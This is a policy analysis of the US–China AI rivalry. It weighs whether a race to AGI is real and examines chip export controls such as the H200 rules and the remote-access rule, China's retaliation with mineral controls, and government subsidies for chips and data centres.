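The American counterpart is the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House issued that July under the title *Winning the Race*. Its first sentence, which Asia Times quotes, puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the next sentence, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, observes that the administration treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security.

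The plan is closer to China's in its details than its title suggests. The administration wants the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it also identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck. It supports open-weight models because they could become global standards, which would give them "geostrategic value". Apart from cutting regulation, most of its other measures for innovation could appear in a Chinese policy document. These include AI skills training, scientific data sets, robotics, and faster use of AI in government.

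The two governments differ more in how they write about other countries. American agencies are to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects and test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. American policy presents allies largely as customers. According to *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026), the administration wants to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* criticizes the American plan's diplomacy as mainly an effort to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, with export promotion and export controls added.

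American goals have also changed between presidents. Transformer reports that under President Biden, officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. They responded by restricting China's supply of chips. President Trump's advisers have been divided about AGI, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A government with that goal has a reason to sell chips to its rival, and the Trump administration later allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to ship its H200 chip to China under conditions.

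The European Union is a third case, more concerned about depending on the leading AI power than about trailing it. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, to reduce European developers' reliance on foreign infrastructure. These would not make Europe independent, since a gigafactory filled with American-designed chips would still be exposed to changes in US export policy. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian analysis from July 2026, points out that an oil importer can buy from many suppliers, whereas one or two companies control several of the layers that AI depends on. It concludes that self-sufficiency is impossible for nearly all states.

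### The argument that the race is a fiction

The best-known critic of the race story is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. His argument began with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and talk can do so even when no race exists. To encourage collaboration, they also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI. But they accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership.

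Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in his later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He regards the claim that China is already in this race as fiction, but according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

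He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence about China in The Wire China in 2025. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. Transformer's article, by a writer who has co-written a longer study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that the government has made no concerted move to concentrate the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Funding is also much smaller in China. Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that do talk about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

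The other half of the argument is that companies gain from the story of a race with China. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Defence contractors warned Congress about China while competing for Pentagon contracts, and other companies cited China when they opposed regulation. These interests are a good reason to check what the companies say about China, but they do not prove the companies wrong.

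The fiction of a race could become true in a few steps. American officials who believe that China is racing speed up their own programme and restrict China's supplies. Chinese officials notice, and those who favour caution lose arguments. Beijing then puts more money into frontier AI, which confirms what Washington believed. In stag hunt terms, each government comes to think the other is less likely to hold back. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises the same worry. It warns that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

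There is little evidence that this has begun. One anecdote comes from Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. If the prophecy were already coming true, Chinese policy should have shifted towards AGI after July 2025, but the five-year plan's promise to "explore" general AI is at most a small step in that direction.

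### The argument that the race is real

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physics. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, likewise treats an AGI race among the leading powers as fact and expects it to intensify.

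Nobody disputes that companies are racing each other. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, and projections put total American investment in AI computing above $2.8 trillion by 2029. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would say this supports their view that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the excuse. Google would have reason to fear OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

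Military competition is better evidence of rivalry between the two states. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. China's State Council has wanted to use AI for national defence since 2017. Such programmes can create a security dilemma even if neither government believes in superintelligence, because each has reason to fear drones that choose their own targets or software that finds holes in its networks.

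American officials still describe AI as a contest. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else. Earlier that year his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Comparable Chinese statements are hard to find. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also noted the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Two of the three had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

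Some Chinese technology executives do want to build AGI. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general lack of interest, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Wu has made AGI Alibaba's primary objective. The Chinese government could later take over or support such a project, as the US government could with an American one.

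It is hard to tell whether China's restraint is a choice. American export controls and smaller budgets leave Chinese companies almost no chance of matching the Americans on computing power, so their modest spending may be due more to these limits than to preference. If so, the controls are keeping China out of a race it would otherwise join. If Beijing has other priorities, the controls do less for safety and may provoke the race they are supposed to prevent.

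When Washington relaxed its export controls on the H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would surely have taken every chip on offer. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers than about reaching the frontier quickly. The restrictions are therefore evidence that China is not rushing to build superintelligence, but they are weak evidence on whether it is preparing for a contest that lasts decades, because they would suit that aim too.

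AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. Both sides of the dispute tend to blur this distinction. Two governments could mistakenly race when the danger outweighs the prize, so proof that China is speeding up would not show that the United States should do the same.

### How far apart the models are

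Bessent has called the United States an AI superpower and placed China second, "trailing substantially", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. The gap in model quality is narrower. According to the Brookings article on China's several races, early in 2026 V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 at complex reasoning and agent tasks, although DeepSeek probably had far less computing power. Later that year another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*.

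The Austrian analysis found that openly available models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. This still held at the end of 2026, when the strongest public models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind. Such comparisons can understate the American lead, since a company may keep its most capable model to itself. They may also overstate what Chinese developers achieved through their own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported distillation of their models, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among three Chinese companies responsible. Brookings thinks distillation probably explains only part of the Chinese companies' progress, because they also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

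In a review of writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who thought the race story exaggerated China's capabilities. The results above show that China's models are now too good for that criticism to hold. The story may still exaggerate China's intentions, and progress on benchmarks is poor evidence about those, because a company that wants to sell cheap and useful AI to factories would also try to build very good models.

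The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Chris McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that a country's total computing power matters most, since engineers can to some extent combine many weaker chips to do the work of better ones. Brookings expects Chinese developers to keep trailing in compute for the foreseeable future unless American controls or China's chip industry change a great deal.

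### Several contests, and which of them are zero-sum

*The Algorithms of August*, a 2018 article from the Center for a New American Security, predicted many AI arms races, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly suggests that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition. The definition also determines whether the competition is zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses.

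*Adoption* is mostly not a race. If Chinese hospitals diagnose patients better with AI, American hospitals are no worse off, and both countries could meet every adoption target they have set. Military adoption is the exception, because generals care about being stronger than the enemy. The Action Plan therefore orders regular comparisons of how widely American, competing and hostile security services use AI.

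*Infrastructure* is zero-sum only where both countries draw on the same limited supply. A new power station in Texas takes nothing from China. While advanced chips from Taiwan are scarce, those that one country buys are unavailable to the other. But McGuire describes two increasingly separate systems, with American designs made largely in Taiwan and Chinese designs made in China. As China makes more of its own chips, the two countries compete less for the same supply.

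*Markets abroad* are partly zero-sum. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service. A company that downloads a free Chinese model may buy less from an American one. But the market is growing, many developers use both, and customers gain from lower prices. Wang Jian, who built Alibaba's cloud business, told Semafor in *Token diplomacy* that "having a choice" matters to the rest of the world. Technical standards are closer to zero-sum, because once most of a region has built on one country's system, switching is expensive. Washington and Beijing both say openly that they want other countries to build on their systems, so they are competing for the same thing here. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States had put relatively little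 effort into winning over countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and had concentrated on holding China back.

People disagree most about the contest over *frontier models*, and they disagree more about the technology than about China. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, AI will soon automate AI research, a small lead will grow until nobody can close it, and the winner will be able to disarm everyone else. The contest is then as close to zero-sum as any in history, and a lead of a few months could decide it. Under the extinction doctrine, progress will be just as rapid, but humans will lose control of what they build, so both countries will lose regardless of who finishes first. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without giving any state overwhelming military power. American and Chinese developers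 are then rivals in an ordinary industry, where a lead of a few months brings some extra sales and each side can learn from what the other publishes.

Published strategies suggest that Beijing's planners have so far worked mainly from the third doctrine, while the officials who designed the American chip controls took the first seriously. The strategies do not settle which doctrine is right, but the difference means each government may misread the other. A believer in dominance would see a large Chinese computing cluster as a bid for supremacy, even if its builders want it for factories and hospitals, while a planner in Beijing who regards AI as the new electricity would see an American ban on chips as an attempt to keep China poor.

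## Export controls on chips, and retaliation

Some officials in Washington say the ban on chip sales to China keeps computing power out of weapons, while some in Beijing think it is meant to keep China poor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has rewritten the rules nearly every year since 2022. Some versions fit the American explanation well, while others look more like an attempt to profit from China's need for chips.

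### How a chip control works

The bureau defines the chips it wants to restrict mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Most AI chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a chip's TPP is about the same whichever length its maker advertises. The scores below are calculated from the makers' published speeds.

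| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 |

A chip that scores above the threshold can still be exported with a licence, but whether officials grant one depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. They can also approve a trusted buyer in advance, so that its suppliers need not apply for every shipment.

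Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and anyone selling them controlled goods needs a licence. In 2019 it added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that now designs China's best-known AI chips.

None of this would matter much if China could simply buy from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The foreign direct product rule closes that route by extending American law to goods that foreigners make abroad. It has two tests:

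1. *How the product came about.* Its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment derives from American technology or software.
2. *Where the product is going.* The destination is a restricted country, or the maker knows that a restricted company will receive it.

If a product meets both tests, its maker needs an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out several versions of the rule, covering different technologies, products and destinations. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines or design software, so their products meet the first test. In 2020 the bureau applied the rule to Huawei. From then on, a Taiwanese factory using American equipment to make Huawei's chips needed a licence, even though the factory, the chips and the customer were all in Asia.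 A firm that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of American suppliers it cannot replace.

### From the first ban to the diffusion rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied these tools to China as a whole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines for making them. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Most licence applications for the chips faced a presumption of denial.

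The bureau justified the chip controls on military and human-rights grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, run autonomous military systems and track its citizens. It also called the controls unilateral and promised to replace them if a multilateral export control regime adopted controls on the same technology. Washington has since extended its controls mainly through separate deals with allies.

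The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon began selling China chips that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data condition and rewrote the thresholds (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It also limited performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

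In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. It also added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools, which it said were meant "to impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated in December 2026, a foreign-made tool could now fall under American law if it contained a single American chip. Previously, American parts had to make up more than a quarter of its value.

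The most ambitious rule came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups to stop China from building up computing power through other countries. The United States and eighteen partners could trade in advanced chips without licences. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries had a cap on the total computing power each could receive. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

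Several governments objected to their place in the middle group, and some American companies considered the rule too restrictive. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but it did not formally do so until November 2026. In the meantime it negotiated country by country. When it approved chips for state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both governments reportedly promised to invest in the United States and to keep the chips from China. A draft rule of February 2026, which the bureau retracted the next month, would have made investment in American data centres one of the possible conditions for very large chip orders.

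### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the bureau required a licence for the H20 and at first refused Nvidia's application. President Trump overturned the refusal, and that August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing then quietly blocked the chip, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lamented that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

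In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score. The rule that followed, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a memory-speed limit. The 21,000 limit is just above the score of AMD's MI325X and well below Blackwell's.

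The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Its shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan first have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

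Few chips were shipped for months. In February the State Department was holding up exports for a security review, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). In March, US officials discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, as Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported. Washington eventually approved ten buyers, but by then Beijing was the obstacle. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory, and wanted local companies to buy Chinese chips.

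Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

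### Rented chips and the defence bill

Chinese companies can rent access abroad to chips that they cannot import. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that some used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through data centres in South-East Asia, including those of the company Megaspeed. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to this practice. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to evade the limits on physical shipments.

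The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the rule requires a supplier anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, less than 1 per cent of the chips planned for a single European gigafactory. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot spread a Chinese customer over several sites to stay under the limit. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it is.

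Data centres that already served such customers have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent company. The bureau cited the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

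Congress wants to make some of these limits harder for a president to reverse. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which had not yet come to a vote. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in the same article that it would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for eighteen months and require licences for remote access. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

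### How China retaliated

China cannot withhold advanced chips from the United States, but it dominates the supply of several metals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and most of its germanium, which are used in radar, fast electronics and infrared lenses. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

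Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, because the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines depend on them and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump had raised tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. Washington escalated in September by extending its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed firms, which closed an easy loophole but drew in many subsidiaries. Within two weeks, Beijing in effect announced its own foreign direct product rule, under which it would require licences for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

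Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year and paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended the ownership rule, at first until 10 November 2026 and then until 10 January 2027. Both sides kept their older controls, including the American chip thresholds and China's April licensing rules for rare earths.

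China has also been replacing American technology at home. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on a secret order, Document 79, requiring state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Some people who had seen it called it "Delete A", for "Delete America". The order dates from September 2022, a few weeks before the chip ban, so it was not retaliation for the ban. China's plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030 dates from 2014. American restrictions on Huawei and others may have made such plans more urgent, but Beijing wanted to depend less on foreign technology anyway.

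### Costs for allies and other countries

The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Within weeks of the October 2022 rule, it asked all its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule allowed, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). RANE, a risk consultancy, also expected the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research to struggle to serve Chinese factories that made older chips, because the toolmakers could not always verify how their tools would be used.

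Allied governments have had some room to bargain. In December 2024 Japan and the Netherlands obtained exemptions from the new controls on tools, and Washington expected them to adopt matching restrictions in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). South Korean companies did worse: the memory controls reached their factories in China, and in September 2025 the bureau withdrew advance approval from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, effective at the end of that year. American officials now have more say over what equipment those plants may receive.

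Chinese retaliation also hit companies that had no part in the dispute. In 2025 Suzuki temporarily stopped producing its Swift model because it could not get rare-earth parts, although Japan had not imposed the tariffs that provoked China's controls. Similarly, a chip buyer in Brazil or Thailand has to wait for an American licence under the remote-access rule because somebody else might resell to China.

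### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The 2024 World Bank study by Cao and colleagues, which Aaronson cites as evidence of lost innovation in both countries, predates the H200 sales and the rule on rented chips. It could also measure the effects of the October 2022 ban over only a short period. Evidence on computing power is more recent, but much of it comes from interested parties.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that engineers at China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai that July, repeatedly placed Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One engineer rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, which helps with training large models but does much less to make them cheap to run. Estimates of computing power also leave out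 the time engineers must spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

China's own chip output is also small. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and about 2 per cent in 2027. The H200s that Beijing left in Hong Kong outnumbered Huawei's estimated 2025 output by three to one. At least part of China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore its own government's choice rather than an effect of American controls.

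Smuggling has replaced some of the supply that export controls cut off. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It is hard to judge from such a wide range whether enforcement is improving.

Foreign data centres probably matter more for the best models. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through offshore partners. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the delay if it wanted softer rules, but to play it down if it was seeking investors. If the forecast is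 right, the remote-access rule could slow the leading Chinese developers more than some of the earlier bans did, because those bans still allowed them to rent chips abroad.

Graylin concludes that the controls do hurt Chinese companies, which have not fully escaped them at the frontier. But he thinks the companies have now organised themselves around scarcity, so each further restriction achieves less. Supporters of the controls reply that a two-generation gap is what they wanted. They can also cite projections in Congress that China will not make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028. The evidence supports them more clearly on chipmaking tools. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* predicts that the Dutch block on ASML's most advanced machines will keep China from producing the smallest generations of chips, and Graylin's Chinese contacts thought a usable domestic machine was about five years away.

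### Security measure or beggar-thy-neighbour policy

The security argument for the controls is that military and civilian chips are hard to tell apart. Before 2020, the bureau let American companies sell some dual-use goods to Chinese military firms without a licence if the goods were for non-military purposes. Such assurances are worth little because the Chinese government moves civilian technology into the armed forces, so a control covering all of China may be the only kind that works. The control also costs American companies sales, which makes it hard to argue that its purpose is profit. Rodrik's test asks whether the home economy's gain depends on the harm abroad, and a ban that loses money for the country imposing it is a poor example of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy under that test.

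But American controls have always had competitive aims beyond reducing military risk. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls since 2018 as efforts to preserve the US lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, "including in defense and intelligence".

The H200 rule of January 2026 comes closer to failing Rodrik's test than the original ban did, although it is more generous to China. It gives American customers priority, limits sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and lets the US Treasury collect a quarter of the chips' value as they pass through the United States. Taxing a buyer with few alternatives is a classic way for a dominant supplier to gain at another country's expense. But the gain comes from China only if Chinese buyers pay the tax through higher prices. If Nvidia absorbs it, the money moves from Nvidia's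 shareholders to the US government.

The reversals also make the military explanation harder to accept. In April 2025 Washington considered a chip that scored 2,368 too dangerous to sell freely, and nine months later it was willing to license one that scored 15,832. Officials could answer that the danger depends on how far behind the frontier a chip is, and that the H200 was by then a generation old. That is a reasonable argument if the aim is to protect a lead in AI, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep China from designing warheads, since an H200 simulates a nuclear explosion just as well whether or not Blackwell exists. Asking Gulf states for investment in return for chips has even less to do with keeping technology from the Chinese army.

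China's mineral controls raise the same problem. Beijing describes gallium and rare earths as dual-use goods, and some of them end up in American missiles. Yet it announced its restrictions within days of American measures and suspended them when it got concessions. This pattern suggests that it wanted to make the other side back down. A ban with that purpose is punishment, and Rodrik's national security exception does not cover it, even if Chinese manufacturers earn nothing from the ban.

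### Bargaining power or distrust

A government can trade away an export control only if the other side believes the government might lift it. But being willing to negotiate over a control makes it look less like a security necessity. Some former American officials raised this objection to the H20 and H200 deals, pointing out that Washington had previously refused to negotiate over such controls despite Beijing's repeated requests.

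The truce of 2025 is the best evidence that controls create bargaining power. Washington suspended the ownership rule and got relief from China's newest mineral controls. But both were very recent threats, so trading them away left the two sides roughly where they had been that summer. The chip ban itself has gained Washington less. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* says that, according to the US Trade Representative, the two sides did not discuss chip controls when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then Washington had already offered the H200, and Beijing was turning most of the chips away. Tech Newsday suggested that China might use its own import restrictions as leverage.

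Controls have clearly damaged trust, although it is hard to say how much trust existed before them. The Chinese participants whom Graylin met in Shanghai said their main grievance was now export controls and entity listings rather than tariffs. They were willing to cooperate on AI safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that a shortage of chips also makes AI less safe, because developers use what chips they have for training and leave few for testing. That argument suits companies that want more chips, and Graylin found that they mostly treated safety as legal compliance. Even so, a developer struggling to keep up has a reason to skimp on safety, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

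The Chinese side most often asked for companies to be removed from American lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. A sceptic would say that by agreeing, Washington would give up real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin proposes a conditional trial with a few companies whose work is not sensitive, since the bureau could relist them if Beijing broke its side of the bargain. Huawei has stopped asking. It regards its listing as permanent, so the threat of keeping it listed no longer gives Washington influence over the company.

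Both countries also weaken their own position when they restrict exports. Huang argued for years that denying chips to China would push it to make its own, and some American opponents of the controls want to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia for that reason. The Congressional Research Service notes the counterargument that this dependence may not last, because China could drop American chips once its own are good enough. Beijing faces the same difficulty with rare earths, since every customer it cuts off has a reason to pay for a mine or refinery elsewhere.

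## Subsidies, data rules and investment bans

Few countries make anything scarce enough to be worth an export control, but many more can subsidise a factory, reserve computers for local firms, restrict data transfers or compete for researchers. Most of these policies pass Rodrik's test, because the home economy would gain even if no foreigner lost. Some fail it, and even those that pass can become very expensive when several governments pursue them at once.

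### What governments spend on chips and data centres

China was the first to focus its subsidies on advanced or dual-use technology. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Subsidising the Chokepoint*, finds that 85 per cent of China's subsidy measures covered such technology in 2009–16, compared with 50 per cent of the European Union's and 33 per cent of America's. By 2025–26 the shares had risen to 98, 70 and 76 per cent.

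China's main chip fund, the Big Fund, has received about 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) in three rounds since 2014. In June 2026 Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the technology would have to be Chinese. Local governments already cut electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (Semafor, 2025). *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centres, amid worries that China is building too many.

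The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in its CHIPS Act of 2022. By January 2025 it had awarded $30.7 billion to nineteen companies and lent $5.5 billion more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit worth 35 per cent of their investment if they start building before the end of 2026. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for a 9.9 per cent stake. Intel said the deal freed it from the construction milestones in its original award.

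Other governments have followed:

- **European Union.** The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) puts public and private commitments to factories under the first Chips Act at more than €52 billion. The Commission wants a second act, but has left the largest funding questions to the next EU budget, as Brans (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe’s Semiconductor Strategy*, points out.
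- **Japan.** Under its *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026), Japan has promised more than 10 trillion yen (roughly $65 billion) by fiscal 2030. Its industry ministry nearly quadrupled the annual budget for AI and chips to 1.23 trillion yen in fiscal 2026. One young company, Rapidus, is to get about 2.4 trillion yen in research aid, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026).
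- **South Korea.** The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) describes a five-year fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) for AI, chips and other industries. Half is to come from private investors and financial companies. The government later announced a separate chip fund of about 5 trillion won, mainly for suppliers and chip designers, as GDN Online's *South Korea to launch $35 billion chip fund* reports.
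- **The Gulf.** Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates mostly buy shares through state funds, as with the $40 billion that Saudi Arabia announced in 2024. Such an investment is a subsidy only if a private investor would have demanded better terms, which outsiders can rarely check.

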